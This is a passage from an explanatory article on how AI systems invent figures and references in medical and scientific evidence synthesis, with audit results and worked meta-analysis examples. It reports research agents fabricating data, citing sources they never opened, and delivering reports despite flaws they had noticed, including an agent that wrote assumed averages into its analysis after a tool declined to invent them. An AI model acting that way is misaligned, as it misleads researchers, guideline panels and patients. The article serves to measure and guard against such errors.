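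Supporters can fairly reply that trial protocols have always contained educated guesses, which nobody proposes to ban. But a chatbot can produce hundreds in an afternoon, each in the format of a finding. A more practical reply is to change that format. "Roughly 75%, plausibly 55 to 95%, guessed by a model" is much harder to mistake for a trial result than "75.0% (95% CI 71.2 to 78.8)". The estimate should have no decimal places, patient count or confidence interval, and the label should be in the same phrase or table cell as the number.

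The risk also depends on what researchers do with the estimate. In the method used by Lowe and colleagues, the predictions are used only in the calculation and the published effect comes from the trial's participants, so there is no model figure to copy. A team that uses a prior can publish its result with and without it, which lets readers remove the model's contribution. Neither safeguard works when someone enters a guess in an evidence table beside real study results, because the next person to run a meta-analysis may copy the whole column. The objection holds there, and the cell should stay blank.

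## How often figures and sources are invented

Tests can measure how often current systems fill gaps in an evidence table with invented material, and audits can count some of the inventions that reach published papers. Neither rate can be worked out from the other, because people correct or discard much of what models write and nobody records how much.

### Research agents without the data they need

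*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* presents AutoResearchEval, a benchmark that turns 100 published studies from seven fields into research tasks. Each task described what was known and what remained unresolved, but not the study's findings. Eight research agents, each a different model running in one of three software frameworks, worked through every task without human help, from the first idea to a finished report. A judging agent then checked the reports from these 800 runs against their code, logs and data files for 45 kinds of failure.

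The judge found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 each made up measurements, tables or charts during the analysis in 3 of 100 runs, while Qwen3.7-Max did so in 36 of 100. All three models ran inside the same software, so the difference probably comes from the models. Invented references and data that could not be traced to a source were more common, ranging from 13 runs for GLM-5.2 to 61 for GPT-5-mini.

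With 100 runs per agent, the low rates are imprecise. If we treat the tasks as a random sample, 3 in 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.6% to 8.5%, and 36 in 100 with a true rate from about 27% to 46%. The judge also makes mistakes. On 50 runs labelled by human experts, about 85% of the failures it reported were ones the experts had found, and it caught about 81% of the failures the experts found. Those figures are averages over all 45 kinds of failure, so the judge could be more or less accurate on invented results. One or two false alarms could noticeably change a count of three.

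Unsupported claims were common in every agent's reports. In 60.5% of runs, the report contained claims that nobody could trace to the agent's code or logs, and in 77.5% the conclusion did not follow from the method. These rates barely differed between agents, whereas invented evidence was much rarer in the strongest ones. The paper's explanation is that agents need no special ability to avoid unsupported claims, only to compare the report with the files before release, and nothing in these systems required that check. In 82.5% of runs, the agent noted a serious flaw while reviewing its own work but delivered the report without fixing it.

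Some of the unsupported claims were numbers. An agent running on GPT-5-mini reported that removing half the connections in a small neural network cut its energy use to about 596 picojoules. The agent's data file gave 1,191.4 picojoules both before and after the removal. The agent had halved the figure in the text, assuming that the hardware would skip the missing connections.

Two agents reported unreliable numbers in different ways when comparing companies' sustainability ratings. GLM-5.2 retrieved 17 ratings of five companies but analysed them with false precision. It reported a 95% confidence interval of 7.0 to 13.3 for how much one company's ratings varied, and correlations of exactly 1 or −1 between rating agencies that had only two companies in common, although any two points lie on a straight line. MiniMax-M3 gave six ratings for Volkswagen and cited a company web page as the primary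 source, but according to its logs it never opened that page, and its attempts to open similar addresses failed. The ratings could have come from search results or training and may be correct, but they are unverifiable. They also mattered to the conclusion, because Volkswagen showed the largest disagreement between agencies in the data.

### The poultry-feed meta-analysis

The benchmark's clearest example from evidence synthesis is the meta-analysis mentioned earlier, in which an agent reconstructed missing averages. The agent, also running on MiniMax-M3, was pooling trials to estimate how different amounts of a feed ingredient affected weight gain, apparently in poultry. When it requested one source's averages, measures of spread and p-values, the web tool responded that the tables were unreadable and that it could not "fabricate or estimate" the numbers.

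The agent then wrote the numbers into its analysis script. In a comment on a trial by Menten and colleagues, it assumed that control animals gained about 2,800 grams. In another comment, it put the control group's reported gain over 42 days at about 3,110 grams. The agent used baselines like these and fragments of description to fill in an average for each group. It then converted the averages to Hedges' g (the difference between two group averages divided by their standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size) and pooled the results.

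The output looked like that of any meta-analysis. The pooled effect of 0.29 quoted earlier was for a 5% dose. At 15%, the effect was −2.55 with a p-value of 0.047, which the agent called "significantly negative". This would mean that the treated animals gained 2.55 standard deviations less than the controls, an enormous difference. The p-value is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Under the usual normal approximation, it implies a standard error of about 1.28 and an interval from roughly −5.1 to almost zero, so slightly different assumptions about the missing averages might have made the result non-significant.

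The interval also leaves out the main source of doubt, which is that a group average may be wrong because the agent assumed it. It reflects only chance variation between animals.

The evaluators treat the case as borderline because some values were genuine and the agent called the step a "reconstruction". The agent also declined at one point to fabricate data. They place the case between inventing results and another of their categories, validating a conclusion with data built to fit it, but still count it as invention. That seems right, because a reader who sees only "0.29 (−0.07 to 0.94)", and not the label in the script, has no reason to suspect that part of the input was assumed.

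### Guesses and missing studies

Short factual questions give a simpler measure of what models do when they lack an answer. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis calculates how often a model guessed instead of abstaining on the questions it failed to answer correctly. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of these questions at maximum effort. In late October, the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

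The 59% rate applies only to questions the model doesn't answer correctly. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly and guesses wrong on 59% of the rest, about 18% of all its replies are wrong. The questions aren't about trial results, so the rate at which a model invents a missing standard error could be higher or lower.

Chatbots that can search the web now invent few references. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, all with web search, on the questions of 20 Cochrane reviews published in mid-2026, after the models' training data ended. The prompts asked for individual primary studies and presented the user as a patient, a clinician or a researcher. The team ran each prompt four times with each model, for 720 answers in total.

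Of roughly 7,700 references in those answers, 23 (0.3%) matched no real publication. All 23 came from Claude and made up about 0.8% of its references. Another 3.0% led to a real study but got a detail wrong, such as the author, year or journal. In the earlier test of 26 models without web search, even the best model invented about one reference in ten. Search is the most likely reason for most of the gap, but the two tests also used different models and prompts, which may explain some of it.

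Leaving studies out was a much bigger problem. The average answer cited 39.2% of the studies that the Cochrane reviewers had included, ranging from 17.3% for Gemini to 63.1% for ChatGPT. All 720 answers together missed about a quarter of them. The chatbots were also more likely to find large trials, with the odds rising by 50% for each doubling of sample size. If small and large trials gave different results, a chatbot could correctly quote every study it found and still give a misleading overall figure.

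Liu and colleagues checked whether the cited studies existed, but not whether the chatbots reported their results correctly.

### The Lancet audit

Invented references are the only chatbot inventions that researchers have counted on a large scale in published papers. In May 2026, *The Lancet* published an audit by Maxim Topaz, a health researcher at Columbia University, and colleagues. It covered about 2.5 million papers from January 2023 to mid-February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles.

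CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) explains how the audit worked. Many references carry an identifier that should lead to the cited article's record. Software fetched that record and compared it with the title and other details in the reference. If the two didn't match, the team put the reference through several filters and searched for it in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. They called a reference fabricated if it appeared in none of the four, and treated it as an ordinary error if the article existed under a different identifier.

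An audit of 97.1 million references classed 4,046 as fabricated, in 2,810 papers. The detection system's precision was 91%, which suggests that around 360 of the 4,046 were real publications. The audit is more likely to have undercounted fabricated references than overcounted them. Practical Neurology notes that the audit excluded references without PubMed identifiers and that the team did not estimate what share of fabricated references the system caught.

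In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one invented reference. The share was one in 458 for papers from 2025, and one in 277 for those from January to mid-February 2026. The number of invented references per 10,000 papers rose from 4 to 56.9. Most affected papers (91%) had only one or two, but in a 2025 paper about a surgical technique, 18 of the 30 references that the team could check were invented. The invented references named real urologists as authors and fitted the paper's narrow topic.

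The rise became substantial in mid-2024. This timing is consistent with chatbots spreading in 2023 and papers usually taking 100 to 200 days to be published, but the audit could not establish the cause. Paper mills (businesses that sell manuscripts) and changes in which journals the archive indexes may also have contributed.

Some non-existent references are older than chatbots. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, examined one that was cited in papers dated 2019 and 2021. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay (2025) warns that Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists. Someone who looks up an invented reference may therefore find an entry for it and believe it is real.

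Review articles had a higher rate than other papers, at 16.7 against 10.6 per 10,000. News reports differ on whether these rates count invented references or papers containing them, but only papers fit the audit's totals. The 2,810 affected papers come to about 11.4 per 10,000, which lies between the two rates and close to the lower one, as expected if reviews are a minority. The 4,046 invented references come to 16.4 per 10,000 papers, which would fit only if nearly all papers were reviews. In an interview with the Chinese journalist 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, Topaz attributes the difference to reviews having longer reference lists and to researchers often using AI to summarise a large literature. The longer lists alone could explain much of the gap, because a paper with twice as many references has about twice the chance of containing an invented one.

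Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit, according to an announcement by the University of Eastern Finland, a co-author's institution. They had acted on about 45. Many of the others were recent, and investigations take time, but readers had no warning in the meantime.

### The estimate of 146,932 invented references in 2025

*LLM hallucinations in the wild*, the source of the estimate quoted earlier, arrives at a much larger number by estimating the total instead of judging each reference. The researchers extracted 111 million references from papers in PubMed Central and from preprints (papers posted before peer review) on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. They looked up every title in large databases and then in Google Scholar. Even before chatbots, a small and steady share of titles had no match, because of garbled text or obscure sources. The researchers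 treated that share as normal error and counted only the excess as invented.

By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN, which covers social science and law. That came to about 12,700 invented references in one month. The 2025 total of 146,932 is partly a projection, because it assumes that the trends continued from August to December.

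The estimate for PubMed Central alone is 8,140 invented references in August 2025, twice what the Lancet audit found there in more than three years. The audit checked about 39 references per paper, so even its peak rate, in early 2026, is only about one invented reference in 7,000. The excess method gives one in 370, nearly 20 times the audit's peak rate.

The estimates differ mainly because the two methods can detect different references. The Lancet audit checked only references with a PubMed identifier, which a chatbot's invented references often lack. The excess method includes references without one, but it would also count any other unmatched references that became more common after 2022. The researchers tried to limit this by removing non-academic sources, and they report a higher rate in arXiv papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing. The Lancet figure is best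 read as a minimum, and the larger estimate as a reasonable guess at the full size of the problem. Both methods show a steep rise starting in mid-2024.

Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) also cites an estimate by *Nature* that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 might contain invalid AI-generated references. That estimate agrees better with the larger number, since the Lancet audit found only 2,810 affected papers over the whole period it covered.

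### Whether invented references are becoming rarer

In late November 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". The test by Liu and colleagues gives this claim some support, since current chatbots with web search invented only 0.3% of their references.

The published record does not yet show a fall. One audit's data end in August 2025 and the other's in February 2026, and the problem was still growing at the end of both periods. Most papers published in early 2026 were submitted in 2025, so they can't reflect the chatbots that people used in mid-2026. If better tools have reduced the problem, the effect should appear in papers from late 2026 and 2027.

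How researchers use the tools also matters. Tay writes that almost all invented references come from people using general-purpose chatbots that do not look anything up. He also cites a survey of 97 researchers, of whom 41.5% copied formatted references into their papers without checking them. A chatbot's search feature does not help if the user has turned it off or if the model answers from its training without searching.

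### These audits count references, not values

Neither audit checked research results, and no study of comparable size has measured how many published percentages, effect sizes or confidence intervals chatbots invented. The counts of invented references can't be used to estimate this, because an invented reference may support only a general remark in an introduction, with no number attached. An author can also cite a genuine reference for an invented response rate, which neither audit would detect.

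*LLM hallucinations in the wild* also describes invented titles as the easiest type of citation error to detect, and says that real references attached to claims they don't support are more common.

The rates from AutoResearchEval can't be applied to published papers, because its agents worked alone, on tasks where the necessary data were often hard to obtain, and nobody reviewed their reports. In most of the tests described earlier, models that were given the trial report invented around 1% of values or fewer. The share of invented values in published reviews is therefore unknown, and it probably depends more on how authors use chatbots than on which one they choose.

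### From a chatbot's answer to a guideline

Suppose a doctor is writing a narrative review, which summarises a topic without a systematic search. The doctor asks a chatbot how well a drug works and copies "78.4%" and the chatbot's reference into the text. A later paper repeats the figure and cites the review. Its readers don't see the invented reference, because the new citation leads to a real article. A guideline panel may then find 78.4% in both publications and treat them as independent confirmation, although both took the figure from one chatbot answer.

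Even careful authors can miss an invented reference. Topaz told 林 that the audit grew out of his own near miss. He had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and had checked all the references because he knew that such tools invent things. He still missed a false one that the chatbot had added, and learned of it only when the journal's editor questioned it.

Editors and peer reviewers miss most invented references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions, and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. The rate was clearly lower only in the top tenth of journals by impact, and clearly higher only in the bottom tenth.

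A properly conducted systematic review should stop invented trial results from spreading, because reviewers take results from the original trial reports and an invented trial has no report. The risk is greatest where reviewers copy values from earlier reviews to save time, and in numbers outside the meta-analysis. Guideline panels, for example, often multiply a pooled risk ratio by an assumed risk for untreated patients. With a risk ratio of 0.8, treatment prevents 4 events per 100 patients if the assumed risk is 20%, and 8 if it is 40%. An invented value for the assumed risk, taken from a narrative review, could therefore double a drug's apparent benefit without changing the meta-analysis.

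In Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*, Topaz says that some of the 18 invented references in one paper have since appeared in other papers and in systematic reviews that inform clinical care. This is evidence that invented references spread, but it does not establish that a false number came with them or that a panel changed a recommendation as a result.

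### Documented retractions

*谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes three papers that journals retracted over invented references. *PNAS* published one of them, a commentary on the ageing brain, in September 2025 and retracted it in July 2026. Its authors said they had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed identifiers into formatted references and had not checked the output. Most of the dozen or so references did not exist in public databases, and *PNAS* also objected to an AI-generated illustration. Copilot apparently replaced details of real sources with false ones during what looked like a clerical step. A reviewer who asks a chatbot to reformat an extraction table runs the same risk with numbers.

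The *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a paper on biased algorithms in May 2026. Its author had used AI to find and understand sources without verifying them, and the journal also reported signs of manipulated peer review. In December 2025, a paper on 40 years of falling fertility in Hong Kong was withdrawn two months after publication because AI had invented some of its references.

None of the three retractions was based on an invented numerical result. That is weak evidence that such results are rare, because it is harder to prove that a value is false than that an article doesn't exist. A few database searches can show that an article doesn't exist, but an editor needs the trial report, the data or the authors' records to show that nobody measured a response rate of 78.4%. The authors may not remember which numbers came from the chatbot.

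## How much one invented value changes a pooled result

An invented value may barely change the pooled result of a meta-analysis, or it may make a useless drug look effective. The size of the change depends mainly on how far the value is from the real ones and how small its standard error is.

### The pooling formula

The basic method gives each study a weight of one divided by the square of its standard error. Deeks and colleagues call it the inverse-variance method, since the variance is the standard error squared:

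pooled estimate = Σ(Y / SE²) / Σ(1 / SE²)

Here Y is a study's effect size, SE is its standard error and Σ means the sum over all the studies. The standard error of the pooled estimate is 1/√Σ(1/SE²). Each study's weight is 1/SE², so halving a study's standard error gives it four times the weight.

Reviewers pool risk ratios as natural logarithms. A risk ratio of 1, meaning no difference between the groups, has a logarithm of 0, and a lower risk in the treated group gives a negative number. In this constructed example, three real trials have measured deaths on a drug and found little or no effect, and a chatbot has supplied a fourth "trial":

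| Study | Log risk ratio | Standard error | Weight (1/SE²) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real trial A | −0.10 | 0.20 | 25 | 15% |
| Real trial B | 0.05 | 0.25 | 16 | 10% |
| Real trial C | −0.05 | 0.20 | 25 | 15% |
| Invented trial | −0.50 | 0.10 | 100 | 60% |

Without the invented trial, the weights add up to 66 and the pooled log risk ratio is (25 × −0.10 + 16 × 0.05 + 25 × −0.05) / 66, or −0.045. This converts to a risk ratio of 0.96 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.22), so there is no good evidence that the drug prevents deaths. With the invented trial, the risk ratio is 0.73 (0.62 to 0.85), and a reader would conclude that the drug cuts deaths by about a quarter.

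If the chatbot had given the same effect with a standard error of 0.25, the invented trial would have 20% of the weight and the pooled risk ratio would be 0.87 (0.70 to 1.09). That interval includes 1, so the apparent benefit would no longer be statistically significant. The chatbot's answer would differ only in reading "0.61 (0.37 to 0.99)" instead of "0.61 (0.50 to 0.74)", and the false precision of the narrower interval is enough to change the conclusion. This error is realistic because models often produce intervals that are too narrow.

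The change in the pooled estimate equals the invented study's share of the weight multiplied by its distance from the average of the real studies. In the first case, that is 0.60 × −0.455, or about −0.27 on the log scale.

### What a random-effects model protects against

The basic method used here is a fixed-effect analysis, which attributes all differences between trial results to chance. A random-effects model allows the true effect to vary from trial to trial. It estimates the variance of the true effects, called tau-squared (τ²), and adds it to each trial's squared standard error, so the weights become 1/(SE² + τ²).

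The DerSimonian–Laird method estimates τ² from how much more the results vary than expected from their standard errors. In the first case, the estimate is 0.057, more than five times the invented trial's variance of 0.01. Adding τ² to every trial's variance makes the weights more equal. The invented trial's weight falls from 60% to 34%, and the pooled risk ratio becomes 0.82 (0.61 to 1.10).

DerSimonian–Laird was the only method in Cochrane's review software until 2024. The default is now restricted maximum likelihood, which gives nearly the same answer here, 0.82 (0.62 to 1.08). The software also prompts users to apply the Hartung–Knapp–Sidik–Jonkman adjustment, which allows for uncertainty in τ². With the DerSimonian–Laird estimate, the adjustment gives a wider interval, 0.54 to 1.24.

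A random-effects model therefore limits the influence of a single, very precise study that disagrees with the rest. But the estimate has moved from 0.96 to 0.82, and the model treats the disagreement as real variation between trials. A reader might conclude that the drug works in some groups of patients and look for the reason. Deeks and colleagues recommend first checking that the data are correct, because strong disagreement can indicate an extraction error.

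The protection disappears if the invented result doesn't differ enough from the others. With a standard error of 0.25, the estimated τ² is zero, so the DerSimonian–Laird and fixed-effect results are the same. The protection also weakens if several invented results agree with each other. With two invented trials at −0.50, each with a standard error of 0.10, the random-effects result is 0.75 (0.60 to 0.93), which again looks like a benefit. When trial results differ, the random-effects model gives small trials more weight than a fixed-effect analysis would, so a set of small invented trials could have more influence under it.

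### Removing one study at a time

Reviewers often test a pooled result by repeating the calculation with each study left out in turn. This works well in the fixed-effect example with one invented trial. Leaving out any one of the real trials gives a risk ratio of about 0.70, while leaving out the invented one gives 0.96. This shows that the whole benefit depends on one study, and a reviewer who then looks for that study's report won't find one.

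With two invented trials, the fixed-effect result is 0.68 (0.60 to 0.77). Leaving out one of them only raises it to 0.73 (0.62 to 0.85), because the other remains, and leaving out a real trial gives about 0.66. The result appears robust because all five leave-one-out analyses show a significant benefit. Under the random-effects model, leaving out one invented trial makes the interval include 1, which should prompt a closer look, but the estimate is 0.82 instead of the correct 0.96.

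Statisticians call it masking when one outlier hides the effect of another. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) describes masking in data analysis generally and deals with it by removing points step by step, so that the search can find influential groups. In a small meta-analysis, reviewers can also leave out each pair of studies in turn, since five trials make only ten pairs.

Reviewers also do better to choose which values to leave out by where they came from. If a model supplied eight of the values in a review, the reviewers can rerun the analysis without any of the eight, even those that agree with the rest. Deeks and colleagues warn that excluding studies because of their results can introduce bias. Excluding values because nobody has traced them avoids that problem, unless the untraced results differ systematically from the others.

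### Retracted trials

No one has counted the chatbot-invented values in published meta-analyses. The closest large body of evidence concerns retracted trials, which reviewers included in good faith and journals later withdrew. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a study in *The BMJ* known as VITALITY, identified 1,330 retracted randomised trials. Of these, 312 had entered meta-analyses in 847 systematic reviews, and the team found no meta-analysis that included the remaining trials, about three quarters of the total.

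The team exactly reproduced 3,902 of these meta-analyses from the published data, then removed the retracted trials and ran them again. The direction of the effect changed in 8.4% of the meta-analyses, its statistical significance changed in 16.0%, and both changed in 3.9%. The size of the effect changed by more than half in 15.7%. Most of the meta-analyses included only one retracted trial, and in the median meta-analysis retracted trials made up a sixth of the studies.

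Some results changed direction when the retracted trials were removed. Four trials of blood-pressure drugs called ACE inhibitors had shown an average gain in walking distance of 126 (interval −95 to 346). Without the two retracted trials, the result was a loss of 47 (−71 to −24). In a comparison of two anti-nausea drugs, 16 of the 19 trials were retracted. The risk ratio was 1.36 (1.05 to 1.77) with them and 0.94 (0.67 to 1.33) without them.

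Small meta-analyses were the most likely to change direction, with odds 2.6 times as high for ten studies as for 20 or more. Results on harms changed direction more often than results on benefits (11.6% against 8.0%), probably because harms are rarer and fewer trials report them.

These percentages include more than the effect of false data, because removing any trial, even a sound one, can change a result. When Xu and colleagues separately removed trials that journals had retracted for reasons unrelated to their data, such as ethical or publication problems, the significance of 16.0% of meta-analyses changed, about the same as the 15.7% for trials with data problems. They didn't remove sound trials of similar size for comparison, so much of the change may reflect how fragile small meta-analyses are.

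Other estimates vary. The French research centre CRESS describes a recalculation of 166 meta-analyses in which 96% of the new estimates stayed within the original confidence intervals, although 11% of the results changed statistical significance. *The relationship between methodological quality and the use of retracted publications* cites one study of 229 meta-analyses in which removing retracted work made no significant difference, and another in which removing it altered more than half of 22 meta-analyses. Results can depend heavily on which meta-analyses researchers choose, so the VITALITY figures, which come from the largest sample, are the best guide.

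Xu and colleagues traced 68 reviews with substantially altered results to 157 guideline documents. This shows that guideline panels used the reviews, but not that any recommendation was wrong. For example, a guideline cited the review containing the anti-nausea comparison but did not use that result. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that only 5% of affected systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction.

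### Ivermectin

In early 2021, several meta-analyses suggested that ivermectin, a cheap drug against parasites, greatly reduced deaths from COVID-19. NEJM's *The Rise and Fall of Ivermectin* (2022), by the journal editor Paul Sax, describes one of them. Andrew Hill, a clinical researcher, first presented a risk ratio for death of 0.17 (0.08 to 0.35), an 83% reduction. After the team added more studies, the published version gave a 56% reduction, which was still highly significant.

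One of the largest trials behind these results was an Egyptian study by Elgazzar and colleagues, available only as a preprint. It reported that deaths fell by more than 90%. The preprint server withdrew it in July 2021 over plagiarism and anomalies in the data, shortly after Hill's meta-analysis appeared. Hill offered to retract the meta-analysis and wrote a new one.

Hill, Mirchandani and Pilkington (2022) separated the trials by quality in *Ivermectin for COVID-19*. The potentially fraudulent trial had a risk ratio of 0.08 (0.02 to 0.35), while the trials at low risk of bias had a pooled risk ratio of 0.96 (0.56 to 1.66).

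The one trial had a wide interval, so it gets only about 13% of the weight when pooled with the low-risk trials alone. Its result was so extreme that adding it still moves the risk ratio from 0.96 to roughly 0.70 (0.42 to 1.17). That interval includes 1, so the significant benefit also depended on other trials of poor quality.

Removing the Elgazzar trial from another review changed the certainty of the result more than the estimate. *Ivermectin for Prophylaxis and Treatment of COVID-19*, by Cruciani and colleagues, pooled three reports on 304 patients with severe disease. Deaths were 17 percentage points lower with ivermectin, with an interval from 24 to 10 points lower. Without the trial, deaths were 14 points lower, but the interval ran from 30 points lower to 2 points higher, so the result no longer clearly showed a benefit. The reviewers had run this check before they knew the trial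 had been withdrawn, which their later *Correction* says they were unaware of when they submitted the paper in August 2021.

*Ivermectin under scrutiny* pooled deaths from ten trials and found an odds ratio, another comparison of risk between two groups, of 0.51 (0.30 to 0.88). Leaving out one trial at a time worked less well here. It identified one influential trial, which was not Elgazzar's, but splitting the trials by quality showed that the problem was wider. The odds ratio was 0.35 in trials at high risk of bias and 0.89 (0.52 to 1.52) in those at low risk.

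The evidence now points to little or no benefit from ivermectin. *The role of ivermectin in the prevention and treatment of SARS-CoV-2 infection*, a later meta-analysis, found risk ratios for death of 0.94 (0.74 to 1.20) in hospital patients and 0.88 (0.55 to 1.42) in outpatients. The early errors did not involve a chatbot, but they show how far a few untrustworthy results can move a meta-analysis when real evidence is scarce and many people are waiting for an answer.

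### Errors in data that models extracted

Recent tests have tracked AI systems' errors through the later stages of a meta-analysis. *MetaRigor* (2026) presents a system for automated meta-analysis and compares it with other agents on trials of a procedure that removes blood clots after a stroke. For a trial called SELECT2, the agents had to extract deaths within 90 days, which were 68 of 177 patients with the procedure and 71 of 171 without it. One agent, OpenHands CLI, instead entered deaths in hospital, which were 42 of 178 and 44 of 174.

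Both pairs of numbers happen to give a risk ratio of 0.93. The misattributed figures would still change the meta-analysis because they include fewer deaths, which increases the standard error and would give the trial only about half its proper weight. They would also shrink the risk difference from 3.1 to 1.7 percentage points.

Another agent, meta-pipe, made a more serious error. In the treated group of a second trial, 36 patients had died or needed constant care after 90 days, but the agent reported 58. If the other numbers were right, this would multiply the trial's risk ratio by 1.6, an error of 0.48 on the log scale. That is almost as large as the invented effect in the constructed example.

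Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?*, reran a whole published analysis using data that models had extracted. The original 2015 analysis tested whether intercropping, which means growing two crops in the same field, uses land more efficiently when the crops' growing seasons overlap less. Researchers had collected the original data by hand, and Lu and colleagues could match 90 of the papers to those records.

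They gave the text of the 90 papers to six open models and tried three methods with each: a single direct request, a two-step procedure and a team of agents. The best average extraction score was 0.577 out of 1. They then fitted the original statistical model to each set of extracted data.

With the hand-collected data, the land-equivalent ratio rose by 0.290 (0.166 to 0.413) as the growing seasons went from complete overlap to complete separation. The ratio is above 1 when growing the crops together uses land better than growing them apart. When asked directly, all six models produced data with a positive slope, and five of the slopes were significant, but most were larger than the slope from the hand-collected data. The closest estimate, 0.295 from Qwen3.6-27B, had an interval that included zero. One of the agent teams' datasets gave a slope but no valid standard error. Lu and colleagues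 conclude that such data can support qualitative exploration but can't replace hand-collected data when the exact size of an effect matters.

Invented values explain only part of these differences. When asked directly, Qwen3.6-27B produced usable tables for only 48 of the 90 papers, so its wide interval may simply reflect missing data. The choice of papers also changed the slope, even when every number was correct. In the hand-collected data, the slope was about 0.211 for all 100 papers in the original dataset and 0.290 for the 90. Lu and colleagues did not test the effect of removing only the unsupported values, so their results combine the effects of omissions, wrong values and inventions. The study used open models and no images, and the strongest commercial systems might do better.

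The agent teams also created too many records. In a sample of eight papers, they produced eight records for one paper that contained three and fifteen for another that contained two. Surplus records can make a dataset look larger than it is and so narrow the confidence interval, even if every number in them appears in the paper.

### When an invented value decides the conclusion

An invented value has the least effect when it has little weight and lies close to the real results, but even a close value can do harm if it is too precise. Suppose the chatbot in the constructed example had put the invented trial exactly at the real trials' average, with a standard error of 0.10. The risk ratio would stay at 0.96, but its interval would narrow from 0.75–1.22 to 0.82–1.11. A guideline panel might then rule out a 20% reduction in deaths, which the real trials do not exclude. Leaving out one study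 at a time would not change the estimate much, so reviewers would have to compare the intervals to notice the problem.

Deeks and colleagues describe the same fault in ordinary practice, where reviewers who fill in missing data with assumed values and treat them as observed typically get confidence intervals that are too narrow. The agent in the poultry-feed case likewise treated its reconstructed averages as observed data.

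The effect of an invented value also depends on how close the real result is to a threshold. In *Do decisions about outliers and influential effects matter?*, Havranek, Irsova and colleagues (2026) tested 358 meta-analyses from psychology, psychotherapy and exercise research, each with at least ten estimates. They used four ways of removing or limiting extreme or influential estimates and two ways of pooling. Dropping the single most extreme estimate typically moved the average by 0.024 standard deviations, compared with a typical effect of 0.4. It changed the statistical significance of only 3.4% of the results.

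Significance changed under at least one method in 11.5% of the meta-analyses. Nearly all of these were already close to the threshold, and strongly significant results almost never changed. The share that changed was 5.0% when the team included only meta-analyses with 20 or more estimates, and 13.5% when it allowed as few as five.

Most of these estimates were presumably real, so the study can't show how often an invented one would change a conclusion. It does suggest that one odd value seldom overturns a large and clear result. Havranek and colleagues note that, in their experience, highly influential estimates are often simple errors, such as typing mistakes. They recommend rereading the source study before deciding what to do.

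Even when there are many real trials, one invented trial can change the conclusion if it is precise enough. Suppose the constructed example had ten copies of each real trial, 30 in all. Their fixed-effect result would be 0.96 (0.89 to 1.03). With a standard error of 0.10, the invented trial would get only 13% of the weight, but adding it would change the result to 0.90 (0.84 to 0.97). The estimate moves much less than it did with three trials, but the interval is now so narrow that a small shift is enough to exclude 1. With a standard error of 0.25, the invented trial would get 2% of the weight and the result would be 0.95 (0.88 to 1.02), which would not change the conclusion.

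Reviewers with limited time should start with the studies that carry the most weight, and check their standard errors as carefully as their effects. They can also work out how large an error in a value would have to be to change the conclusion. In a review with three trials and a borderline result, almost any error could change it, so reviewers should check every number against its source.

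## Testing a figure and tracing it to its source

A reviewer can reject some invented figures with a calculator, before looking for a source, because their numbers can't all be true at once. The answer "response rate 78.4% (95% CI 76.1 to 80.7) in 120 patients", constructed as an example, fails two such checks.

### Arithmetic on the reported numbers

A response rate is the number of patients who responded divided by the total number of patients, and both must be whole numbers. With 120 patients, 94 responders give 78.3% and 95 give 79.2%, so a rate of 78.4% is impossible.

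The interval fails as well. Its limits lie 2.3 percentage points from the estimate, so the standard error is 2.3 divided by 1.96, or about 1.17 points. Rearranging the formula for the standard error of a percentage gives the number of patients needed for that precision:

n = p(1 − p) / SE² = 0.784 × 0.216 / 0.01173² ≈ 1,230

With 120 patients, the interval would run from roughly 71% to 86%. Other standard formulas move these limits by about one percentage point, far too little to explain the difference.

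The whole-number test is a version of GRIM, a test for averages of whole-number data that Brown and Heathers published in 2017. If 20 people rate their pain in whole numbers from 0 to 10, the average has to be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.47 is impossible. A related program, statcheck, recalculates p-values from the test statistics reported with them. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* also describes the Carlisle method, which tests whether the groups in a trial looked as similar at the start as random assignment would make them. In an analysis of 5,087 trials, the Carlisle method flagged about 1.6% of the unretracted trials as highly improbable.

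The whole-number test works best for small studies. With 120 patients, only 121 of the 1,001 percentages from 0.0 to 100.0 are possible, so a percentage picked at random would fail about 88% of the time. With 1,000 patients or more, every percentage with one decimal place is possible, so the test is useless. The test also requires a patient count, which a chatbot may not give.

Invented numbers can still be consistent with each other. On the log scale, a risk ratio should lie midway between its limits, which makes it equal to the square root of their product. The invented trial in the constructed meta-analysis described earlier passes this check. Its risk ratio was 0.61 with an interval of 0.50 to 0.74, and √(0.50 × 0.74) rounds to 0.61.

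Simple programs can run these tests on a whole extraction table. Language models are less suitable unless they run code. *Potential and limitations of a large language model in the statistical review of comparative categorical data* (2026) describes unguided models as unreliable for precise calculations. The researchers therefore gave DeepSeek-V3.2 a fixed set of formulas and refined the instructions on 20 published articles. They then compared its results on 20 new manuscripts with a senior statistician's.

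### Honest figures that fail

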